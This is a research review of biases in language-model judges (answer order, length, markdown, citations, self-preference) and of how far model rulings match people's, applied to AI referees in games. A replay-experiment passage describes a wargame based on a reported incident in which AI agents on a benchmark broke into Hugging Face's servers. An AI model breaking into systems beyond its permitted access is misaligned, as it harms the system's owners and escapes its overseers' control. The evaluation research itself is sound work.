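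If a judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, it can match a fixed human choice in at most one of the two orders. A judge with flip rate *f* can therefore agree with people at most 1 − *f*/2 of the time across both orders. The net preference shows which position the judge favors.

*Reliability without Validity* summarises early studies that found flip rates of 25 to 50 per cent. It also audited 21 judges for bias in spring 2026. Net preference on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows seven of the judges, and its last column gives Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs on MT-Bench.

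| Judge | Net preference | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Agreement with its own reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
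| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Qwen 3 8B has the largest position bias, even though it gives nearly the same verdicts when rerun with the answers in the same order. A judge that always picked the first answer would also give the same verdicts every time. Qwen varies so little between identical runs that its flips when the answers are swapped are almost entirely an effect of order. MiniMax M2.7 flips about as often, but it varies more between identical runs and barely favours either slot, so some of its flips are probably random.

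The published net preferences don't quite match their definition. Without ties, a net preference can be at most half the flip rate, which for Qwen is 0.095. The audit may have reported the difference between the two slots' win rates, which is twice as large, or ties may have distorted the calculation. The figures are more reliable as a rough ranking than as exact amounts.

Answer order often matters more on difficult items. The average flip rate rose from 9.9 per cent on MT-Bench to 17.3 per cent on JudgeBench. Qwen's rate on JudgeBench was 36.7 per cent, so it could match the answer key at most 82 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped slightly less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

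Small and older models do much worse. Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's verdict depended on the order of the answers in 76.2 per cent of 1,120 sampled pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's in 25.3 per cent. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four open model families from 2024 and found reversals in 55.4 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random verdicts. The models chose the answer shown first in 77.8 per cent of all verdicts, which implies that they favoured it in nearly every reversal.

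A judge's position bias can change in direction or size with the task, so low bias on one task is weak evidence of low bias on another. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed with the order on 329 pairs, and on 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net preference of only 0.041 in the MT-Bench audit, yet on SummEval it chose whichever summary came second on 794 of the 908 pairs where its verdict changed.

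A judge may also detect a flaw when two options are shown in one order but miss it when they are swapped. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a sound research design with a copy that had a planted flaw, and they often picked the sound design in only one order. Most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92 per cent of the time.

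People also contradicted themselves on about a third of complex pairs in the human test that Feng and colleagues report. That rate is higher than any judge's flip rate on MT-Bench in the table, but the tasks differ, and the figure doesn't separate an effect of order from ordinary inconsistency.

### Length

In 2023, researchers found that model judges tended to favour longer answers. This distorted leaderboards, because a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. They then calculate the win rate the model would have if both answers were equally long.

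*Reliability without Validity* suggests that length bias has almost disappeared. It correlates the difference in length between the two answers with each judge's verdicts, and all 21 correlations are below 0.011. If all differences in length were the same size, a correlation of 0.01 would mean that the longer answer won 50.5 per cent of the time.

This statistic probably cannot detect the bias. Even an unbiased judge should show some correlation on MT-Bench if longer answers are often better, and Chen and colleagues could reproduce most of the benchmark's human votes from surface form alone. The correlations are also surprisingly small, given that chance typically moves a correlation by 0.01 to 0.02 in a sample of 2,391 comparisons. The order swap is one possible cause. If the length difference keeps its sign when the winning answer moves from the first slot to the second, the two orders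 cancel out, and even a judge that always picked the longer answer would show a correlation of about zero.

A controlled test gives very different results for the same models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared 50 short answers with padded versions that were nearly three times as long and added no facts. The score in the table is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one.

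| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer but had the highest correlation of the five judges. All five could recognise useful length, picking a complete answer over a truncated copy of it 88 to 100 per cent of the time. No people judged the padded pairs, so the test can't show how far the judges differ from human readers.

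*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model judges with people on the same pairs of answers to scientific questions, using 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA. Its regression estimates how much an answer's chance of winning changes when its length advantage grows by one standard deviation, with citations and unique content held constant.

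| Change in the chance of winning, in percentage points | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 | Not significant |

On SciArena, the first three judges favour longer answers and people don't, so the bias should lower agreement. On ResearchQA, people favour longer answers more than the judges do, so removing the judges' preference would probably reduce agreement. Skywork, which its developers trained specifically to compare answers, has no clear length preference on either set and would look better or worse depending on which set a researcher used.

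In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split among the reference labels themselves. The preferred answers tend to be wordier in one dataset, Nectar, but less wordy in another, PPE Best-of-K.

### Formatting, citations and confident wording

The largest bias in Soumik's tests was a preference for markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. Judges compared 50 answers in markdown with the same content in plain prose, presented in both orders. On the same scale as the padding test, the preference was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. It was strongest on technical questions. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics but showed no preference in creative writing.

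Two people, one of them the author, also judged 30 of these pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 97 per cent for every model judge except GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on 53 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but the results fit the idea that most of the model judges share a preference for markdown, while people have no shared preference either way.

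Formatting had much less effect when judges assessed scientific claims. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues edited the claims and recorded whether the verdicts of seven judges changed. Changing the format altered 2.9 per cent of verdicts, and changing the register, such as by making the wording more formal, altered 5.3 per cent. A judge may fall back on appearance when it has to choose between two equally good answers, but it can check a claim against evidence. Refereeing a single action is more like checking a claim than choosing between answers.

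The same judges often missed edits that made a claim go further than its evidence allowed, an effect three annotators had confirmed. Judges changed their verdict in only 21.0 per cent of cases when the edit removed a hedge such as "may", 23.5 per cent when it added an intensifier such as "substantially", and 44.5 per cent when it strengthened a quantifier, for instance from some cases to all. They gave many overconfident claims the same verdict as cautious ones, so they may not have favoured confident wording, but a human reader who spotted the difference would still disagree with them. The annotators had an easier task, though, because they saw the two versions side by side.

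Citations also affect judges that can't check them. On SciArena, citing a wider variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 points with the four judges and by 2 points with people. Hou and colleagues also replaced the publication years in the ResearchQA answers' reference lists with either wrong past years or future years. The past years hurt an answer more, although only the future years are plainly impossible. People penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, but the mismatch had no significant effect on the judges.

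Controlled evidence on fluent but empty reasoning is scarcer. LLMBar, a benchmark that Soumik also used, pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficial appeal. Without special instructions, the five judges chose the better answer in 67 to 84 per cent of 200 pairs. Some of the errors could be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than polish. The most direct test is the Call of Cthulhu benchmark, where spurious reasoning misled models more than any other phrasing.

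### A preference for a model's own text

The simplest test of self-preference counts how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. Early studies found that judges did this often, and a 2024 study of news summaries linked it to their ability to recognise their own writing. But a strong model may pick its own answers because they are better, as a good judge should.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality, and counts only the excess as self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections far above those of other models, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference across its ten judges.

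Difficult questions can also create the appearance of bias. A model that has answered a question wrongly will often be unsure which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replace the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and subtract:

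$$\text{excess} = P(\text{vote for own inferior answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's inferior answer})$$

A test for self-preference can compare how often a model votes for its own inferior answer with how often it votes for another model's inferior answer, when both are up against the same better answer. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers 33.5 per cent of the time, 7.6 points less often than it voted for other models' inferior answers. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own 35.3 per cent of the time, 6.5 points more often than for other models'. About half of the earlier results that the researchers re-examined remained statistically significant.

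On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the excess grew with the size of the Qwen 2.5 model, from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. Other models labeled which answer was better, so some of the excess could reflect quality that those models missed.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues measured this by comparing different judges' support for the same answers, without letting any judge see its own text. Yi's answers received 49.7 per cent support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1 per cent from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Qwen's lift was the same, and the range across the four families was 3.4 to 8.4 points. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families, had made Yi look unbiased because its answers were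 weak and Qwen look heavily biased because its answers were strong.

Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. The judges assigned each word fragment in same-family text about twice the probability they assigned one in other text. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. The effect didn't shrink at all after accounting for human preferences, which suggests that people don't share the bias and that it will lower the judges' agreement with them. The size of the effect in current models is uncertain because the models tested are older and the human preferences came from two annotators.

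### What the remedies fix

Soumik tested several remedies on the same five judges. The table gives the range of changes in agreement with the reference labels, in percentage points.

| Remedy | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Judge both orders and call a tie if the verdict changes | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Score five criteria before the verdict | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reason step by step before the verdict | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
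| All three together | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Judging each pair in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie helps on MT-Bench, where people called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs, but hurts on LLMBar, where one answer is always better and so a tie is always wrong. A reversal shows that the verdict is unstable but not which answer is better. When a judge reverses on more than half of pairs, as in the study by Awuni and colleagues, this rule discards most of the verdicts.

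Length control corrects a leaderboard for length bias without changing the individual verdicts. Telling a judge to ignore length has very little effect. When Hou and colleagues added that instruction, their four judges gave the same verdict as before on 97 to 99 per cent of comparisons. Controlling length in the test data can overcorrect. Chen and colleagues found that RewardBench's length control favoured shorter answers, which were correct in 59.7 per cent of pairs.

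A remedy for one bias can worsen another. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, but it raised GPT-4o's preference for padded answers from −0.04 to +0.26.

Rubrics may have limited effect because they name the criteria without setting how much each one counts. Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges to compare answers on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and detail. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. In a small study of disputed cases, seven people also agreed more often on the attributes (92.8 per cent) than on the winner (57.6 per cent). Keeping each judge's attribute comparisons but learning new weights from reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. If a judge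 overvalues detail, lowering the weight of detail corrects this more directly than describing good answers at greater length, but it requires a few hundred labelled examples.

Using a judge from another developer avoids favouritism toward the judge's own model family but introduces that judge's other preferences. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied this on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. GPT-4.1 compared answers from two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, in both orders, and Yorke averaged the results. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed GPT-4.1 mini's overall score by 0.18 points out of 100 but changed the outcome on 38.3 per cent of prompts, 19 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 judged the same answers again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4 points and changed 35 per cent of outcomes.

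If GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the smaller model from its own family, the other two judges should both have scored that model lower than GPT-4.1 did, but only Claude clearly did. The other judge, o3-mini, is also an OpenAI model, so this is a weak test of family bias.

Changing the instructions had a similar effect. New criteria that put accuracy first moved the score by half a point and changed 26.9 per cent of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than unchanged reruns did. Asking for the verdict alone, without reasoning or an error check, raised the share of ties from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent. Yorke had no human verdicts for comparison, so the study doesn't show which judge or instructions agree most with people.

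A panel of judges from several developers can balance the preferences of different model families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a balanced panel altered 18.5 per cent of outcomes. But the preference for markdown appeared in models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so a mixed panel would not remove it.

### The same biases in a ruling

A referee usually rules on one action at a time, but position can still matter when two players' plans conflict. Suppose the red and blue teams both try to seize the same bridge, and the software always lists blue's plan first. A referee that tends to favour the first plan would then help blue on every turn. Benchmarks avoid this by varying the order, but a game may never do so. A referee whose rulings often change with the order, without favouring either position overall, would be unpredictable but fair to both teams.

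Length is harder to separate from merit in a game. A longer description of the forged pass may mention the right stamp and the change of shift, and a good umpire should take both into account. An umpire is biased toward length only if it also gives better odds when the player adds words without adding facts. In the Call of Cthulhu benchmark, spurious reasoning adds both words and a false argument, so the results don't isolate the effect of length.

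Of these biases, style has the best evidence, because the Call of Cthulhu and *CriticaLLM* studies both tested whether persuasive wording could sway a model judge. The results were mixed. It is unknown whether people would have resisted the wording better, because there are no human rulings on the same statements.

Self-preference could arise in simulations where one model both writes the characters' actions and rules on them, as Concordia and Snow Globe allow. The model might rate an action in its own typical phrasing as more plausible than the same action in a person's words. This would put human players at a disadvantage in a game that also has software players.

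| Bias | What a player would notice | Evidence from referees |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The plan that comes first in the prompt wins more disputes | Untested in the referee studies above |
| Length | Padding a description improves the odds | Not tested separately |
| Style | Claimed expertise or a bogus reason avoids a roll | Tested on 22 models, without human rulings for comparison |
| Self-preference | A player that runs on the referee's model succeeds more often | Untested in the referee studies above |

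## Which cases divide models from people

An overall agreement rate doesn't show which kinds of action a model and a person disagree on. A model that matches a game master on 85 per cent of actions may disagree occasionally on every kind of action, or it may agree on every climb and jump but disagree on half the lies. In the second case, a designer could have a person judge the lies. That only helps if people agree with each other about lies, because otherwise it replaces one debatable ruling with another.

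### How to locate a cluster of disagreements

In the earlier invented example, a human and a model disagree on 30 of 200 actions. A second game master also rules on the same 200. Before looking at any rulings, the researcher sorts the actions by type.

| Action type | Actions | Two people agree | Model agrees with the first person | Only the model passes the action | Only the first person passes it |
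|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical feats | 100 | 96% | 96% | 2 | 2 |
| Persuasion | 60 | 75% | 75% | 9 | 6 |
| Sabotage | 40 | 95% | 73% | 9 | 2 |

The model agrees with the first game master about equally often on persuasion and sabotage. On persuasion, the two people disagree with each other about as often as the model disagrees with the first, and the model is sometimes stricter than the first person and sometimes more lenient, so these cases seem difficult for both people and the model. On sabotage, the people agree on 38 of 40 actions, but the model matches the first person on only 29. Nine of its eleven disagreements favour the player, so the model is probably making an error that the people don't, which a clearer instruction might fix.

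Equal rates don't prove that the same actions are hard for the model and for people. The model's 15 disagreements on persuasion could all fall on the 45 actions where the two people agreed, so the researcher should also count how many fall on the 15 where they disagreed.

Both comparisons need the same statistic. Kappa is safer to compare within an action type than between types, because the mix of successes and failures varies by type. Results for types with few actions are also noisy. With 40 actions, a rate of 73 per cent has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A researcher who checks 20 action types should expect about one to look unusual by chance, so a cluster found this way needs a second test on new actions.

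### Criteria that need interpretation

Models and people tend to agree when a criterion refers to something visible in the text. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, people and a panel of three models answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 chatbot responses to users with delusions or hallucinations. The panel's kappa with the human consensus was 0.97 on whether the response failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion.

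A reader can check for a referral by looking for one sentence. Embellishment is sometimes just as obvious, as when a user claimed magical powers and Llama advised putting up a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". But telling a frightened user to lock the door could count as going along with the delusion or as ordinary reassurance.

The study can't show whether the models or the criterion caused the low figure of 0.34 for embellishment. It reports agreement between the two human raters only for all seven questions together, a kappa of 0.80, and their agreement on embellishment alone could be much lower. The raters also had no clinical training. With 64 responses, the 95 per cent interval around 0.34 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6, assuming about as many yes as no answers.

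Raina and colleagues found a similar contrast in their human-rights cases. Their law students nearly always agreed on whether a legal step was present, which was easy because the step was almost always there. Alpha for the quality of the reasoning was only 0.09 among the students but 0.41 among the model judges.

*CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports human agreement for each criterion. Two or three education researchers and GPT-4.1 scored ten group discussions from 0 to 100 on seven aspects of teamwork. The table shows three of these aspects, and its last column estimates how far a judge's scores would be from a typical person's if the judge gave every discussion the average human score.

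| Aspect | Alpha among people | Average gap between two people | Average gap between model and people | Gap for a judge that always gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict: how the group handles disputes | 0.73 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Compatibility: how well working styles fit together | −0.09 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Context: the who, why and where of the work | 0.11 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 13.7 |

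People's scores were about equally far apart on conflict and compatibility, although the alphas suggest good agreement on conflict and none on compatibility. The discussions varied much more in conflict than in compatibility, which raises alpha for conflict. Human disagreement is clearer on context, where scores differed by 20 points on average.

On compatibility and context, the model's scores were closer to people's scores than those were to one another. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model's scores fall within the range of human variability. But a judge that ignored the discussions and always gave the average score would have done nearly as well, and the model clearly beat such a judge only on conflict. The model's scores also varied less than the human scores on most aspects. Scoring close to the average can therefore look like agreement on the criteria that people dispute, although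 ten discussions are too few for precise estimates.

### Disguised and indirect meaning

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether chatbots help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results. Each of its 270 scenarios has four requests for such help, from most overt to most covert, and one legitimate request. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each chatbot response complied or refused, and three people judged about 200 responses to each kind of request.

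The first column of figures below can be calculated from the published share of unanimous human verdicts because, when three people split, one of the three pairs still agrees. The last column comes from a much larger set, with about 4,000 responses per row.

| Request | Two people agree | GPT-5.5 agrees with the human majority | Claude agrees with the human majority | The two models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
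| Most overt | 86.3% | 87.5% | 88.2% | 96.3% |
| Overt | 95.0% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Covert | 84.8% | 77.7% | 76.6% | 92.4% |
| Most covert | 96.0% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| Legitimate | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

Agreement falls for covert requests among people and models alike, but disguise can't fully explain this, because responses to the most covert requests were among the easiest to judge. The difference may lie in what the user asks for. In one covert request, the user asks how to write up an unfinished experiment so that it doesn't weaken the paper. In the most covert version, the user asks for the missing row of the results table. A chatbot can respond to the first request by objecting to part of the plan and helping with the rest, but in the second it either supplies the row or doesn't.

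Responses that mix refusal with help are hard to classify, and the judges' instructions made this harder. The instructions defined a refusal as giving no useful guidance for misconduct, but also included a category for refusals that still give actionable help.

The responses in the covert row seem to be hard for both people and models, but the models also seem to have a problem of their own. They agreed with the human majority about 7 points less often than two people agreed with each other, although a majority should be easier to match than a single person. The models also agreed with each other on 92 per cent of responses, so they probably share a reading of mixed responses that people don't. Meguimtsop and colleagues don't report the direction of the models' errors, so it is unclear whether the models label too many responses as compliance or too many as refusal.

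Models can also miss what a speaker only implies. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, had 46 model configurations identify the main unmet need in each of 150 invented refugee statements. Two experienced coders had done the same task and disagreed on only eight statements, mostly over whether to choose "inclusivity", which covers discrimination, or "other".

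The models had trouble with both of those categories too. None of the 14 configurations selected for closer study was strong on "other", and six were weak at recognising discrimination. If someone said a clinic turned them away because of who they were, these six tended to record a need for medical treatment. At least 13 of the 14 made disproportionately many errors on physical safety, which wasn't one of the categories that mainly divided the coders. This suggests a weakness specific to the models, though eight disagreements are too few to show much about what people find hard.

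Marston and colleagues also separated near misses from plain errors, a distinction that would be useful for rulings as well. GPT-5.4 matched the human reference on 90.7 per cent of its attempts. On another 9.1 per cent it named a need that the coders had rated important but secondary, and on 0.2 per cent it named one that was absent from the statement. Reasoning before answering raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's alpha with the human reference from 0.65 to 0.84.

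### Incomplete answers and missing elements

In *Beyond Case Law*, a study of Korean fire-safety law by Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), the model judge was stricter than the human graders. GPT-4o answered questions from the public, then graded its own answers against the fire agency's official ones. Two of the researchers also graded its answers.

| Share of all answers | People: correct | People: incorrect |
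|---|---|---|
| **Model: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Model: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The 10.8 per cent is a share of all answers, so it understates how strict the judge was. The judge rejected 15 per cent of the answers that people accepted, and accepted 3 per cent of the answers that people rejected. Its kappa with the human labels works out at 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two people, so most of its disagreement with them isn't explained by answers that people also find hard to judge.

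Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up. The judge's instructions required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the official one. The judge was given only the question and the two answers, while the people also had the relevant legal texts. Chae and colleagues found that the judge often rejected answers for giving details that a brief official answer left out. The people could check those details against the law, but the judge could only compare them with the official answer.

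Judges without a model answer often err the other way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked missing warnings, for instance when a chatbot flatly predicted someone's credit score. In one case, the judge called a response safe in English but called its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning. The researchers concluded that this judge was better at detecting appropriate content than at noticing omissions. In the Call of Cthulhu benchmark, which also gives the referee no model answer, nearly all the errors favoured the player.

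One explanation fits all three studies. A reference answer exposes every departure from it, including harmless ones, whereas a judge without a reference has to work out what is missing. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, a referee given the adventure writer's intended solution might reject a good alternative, while one without it might overlook that the player never dealt with the guard. A checklist may not prevent that oversight, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues had explicitly asked the judge about warnings.

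### Specialist knowledge

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group chose the better of two chatbot answers to 25 questions in its field.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and the experts | 64% | 60% |
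| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and the experts | 68% | 64% |

Telling the model to act as an expert raised agreement by 4 percentage points. In the written explanations, the experts objected to harmful or inaccurate advice, such as a likely diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms, which the model often missed. The model also tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts wanted one that a client could absorb. The model agreed more with people without specialist training than with the experts, which suggests that it judged like an ordinary reader.

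GPT-4 is out of date, but some newer judges also disagree with experts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model judges and medical specialists generally picked the same best system but ranked the others differently, and the models' ratings produced more lopsided wins. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings had an average rank correlation of −0.20 with the specialists'.

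*LitReview Arena* (2026) found that a Qwen judge agreed moderately with experts on whether a literature review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), and less on whether the evidence supported the review's claims. Experts ranked human-written reviews first, but the judge rated them far below GPT-5.2's for overall usefulness, at 310 against 2,490 on the Elo scale used in chess. With a gap that large, it would almost never prefer a human-written review.

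Model judges don't always diverge from experts on specialist material. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model judges and five experts scored 135 examples on three criteria. For validity, the judge's kappa with the combined human labels was 0.82, at the bottom of the range between pairs of experts (0.82 to 0.91). For memorisation and structure, it was well inside the human range. These criteria were narrower than an overall preference, which may have made agreement easier.

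Some tasks are also so hard that experts often disagree with each other, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed with each other 58 per cent of the time, and the model agreed with an individual expert 68 per cent of the time. The ceiling calculated earlier for this level of expert agreement is 70 per cent, so the model's disagreement with experts comes mostly from the same difficulty that divides the experts, though ten pairs are too few to be sure.

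### Safety labels and the rare verdict

Raw agreement on safety labels can be high even when judges don't agree on a single unsafe case. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six models judge 300 chatbot responses on regulated advice, such as finance, and on automated decisions about people. The models also judged 56 responses to requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The study compares the models only with one another, so it shows where they interpret a label differently but not which of them people would agree with.

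| Is the response safe? (English) | Two models agree | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| Violence and similar harms | 92% | 0.60 |

Much of the disagreement about advice seems to come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. If five models called every response safe and a sixth called four in five unsafe, 73 per cent of pairs of verdicts would match, but alpha would be −0.15. Both Claude's position and that of the other models are defensible. Instructions that define "safe" could remove much of this disagreement without changing the models.

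Alpha is also unstable when a verdict is very rare. The six models agreed 99.8 per cent of the time on whether a response to the advice queries was a refusal, but alpha was 0.40. Those figures imply only about three or four refusal verdicts among roughly 1,800. It is more informative to report how often either judge gave the rare verdict and how often both did.

### What to expect in games

Of these studies, only the Call of Cthulhu benchmark tested rulings on game actions. The following expectations are based on these studies and still need to be tested by a direct comparison.

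People, as well as models, will probably disagree about attempts at persuasion, because success depends on a character whose temper and motives the adjudicator has to imagine. Low agreement between a model and one game master would be weak evidence against the model. High agreement on the odds could also mislead if the model gives every appeal about 50 per cent, so a researcher should check how widely its odds vary. Response sets would help to show which bluffs people consider open to more than one ruling. A model that accepts an absurd argument, as many did in the Call of Cthulhu benchmark, is more likely to be making an error than reflecting human disagreement.

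Disagreement about deception may be greatest when the deception partly succeeds, much as it was with the mixed responses in *SciIntBench*. For example, a guard may let the spy through but follow her. Models may also miss a deception that the player only implies. A player who writes, "I mention to the guard that the colonel is waiting for me," may expect the referee to know that there is no such appointment. The strongest current models may do better at this than most of those Marston and colleagues tested.

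Models and people will probably agree more about direct harm than about harm through neglect. Both should rule that a shell hitting an ammunition depot destroys it. A model may be less likely than a person to check whether the player warned the village next door, since the order doesn't mention one.

Agreement should be lower on long causal chains, even between two people, because small disagreements add up over the steps of a chain as they do over the decisions in a single ruling. A model and a person reaching different final outcomes is therefore poor evidence that the model is faulty. Giving both adjudicators the same starting point for each step would show whether the model does worse than people on particular kinds of step, such as those involving delayed or indirect effects.

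## How often a model judge contradicts itself

Many models rule differently when given the same action twice, so a model judge may disagree with a person on one run and agree on the next. Repeat disagreement is the share of outcomes that change when a judge rules on the same actions again. For game actions, the main evidence comes from Epstein's replay experiment.

### Replaying nine games with the same dice

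The games are about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into Hugging Face's servers. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and the next generation of agents, act over six turns, each covering a month. Epstein used nine games with 42 actions each, 378 in all. The players follow a script, so they attempt the same actions whatever the adjudicator decides.

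Each action comes with the player's claimed odds and a list of arguments for and against. New adjudicators ruled on every action, and the software applied the original die roll to each ruling. There were four kinds of adjudicator:

- The rigid one is a formula. It turns the claimed odds into a target and adds one to the roll for each argument in favour and subtracts one for each against, up to three either way, along with any adjustment for resources.
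- The semi-rigid one is a model that starts from the formula's target and may adjust the result within limits, giving reasons.
- The free one is a model that gets the same information but sets the target itself and treats the player's odds as one more claim.
- The panel consists of four models from different developers. Each rules as a free judge, and the median of their odds decides.

Epstein then reran Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under the semi-rigid and free methods. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed, with 95 per cent intervals.

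| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% (1.3 to 4.9) | 15.9% (12.6 to 18.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% (3.7 to 8.5) | 13.5% (10.8 to 16.4) |

Both judges changed far more outcomes under the free method than under the semi-rigid one, and neither changed more under the semi-rigid method in any of the nine games. The direction is unsurprising, since a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. But Gemini kept the formula's target in 92.9 per cent of its semi-rigid rulings and Opus in only 16.4 per cent, yet Opus was more stable, so keeping the number does not fully explain the stability. Opus apparently changed the target in much the same way each time.

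When two runs share a roll, the chance that their outcomes differ equals the gap between their odds. Opus's outcomes differed in 15.9 per cent of repeats, so its odds for the same action moved by roughly 16 percentage points between runs, on average. For example, a player trying the same action might get odds of 60 per cent on Monday and 44 per cent on Tuesday.

### What a different model adds

Replacing Opus with Gemini as the judge changed 7.7 per cent of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 17.5 per cent under the free one. Most of those changes would have happened anyway, because each model's outcomes also vary when its judgements are repeated. That variation averaged 4.4 per cent for the two models under the semi-rigid method and 14.7 per cent under the free one. Epstein subtracts these averages, which leaves 3.3 and 2.8 percentage points, respectively, for the change of model.

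Three points sounds negligible, but it can reflect a sizeable difference between the judges. Suppose that over many runs Opus would pass an action with probability *p* and Gemini with probability *q*. The subtraction then gives

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

An average squared difference of 0.03 could mean that the two judges' chances of passing an action typically differ by about 0.17. It could also mean that they always disagree on 3 per cent of actions and have the same chance of passing each of the rest.

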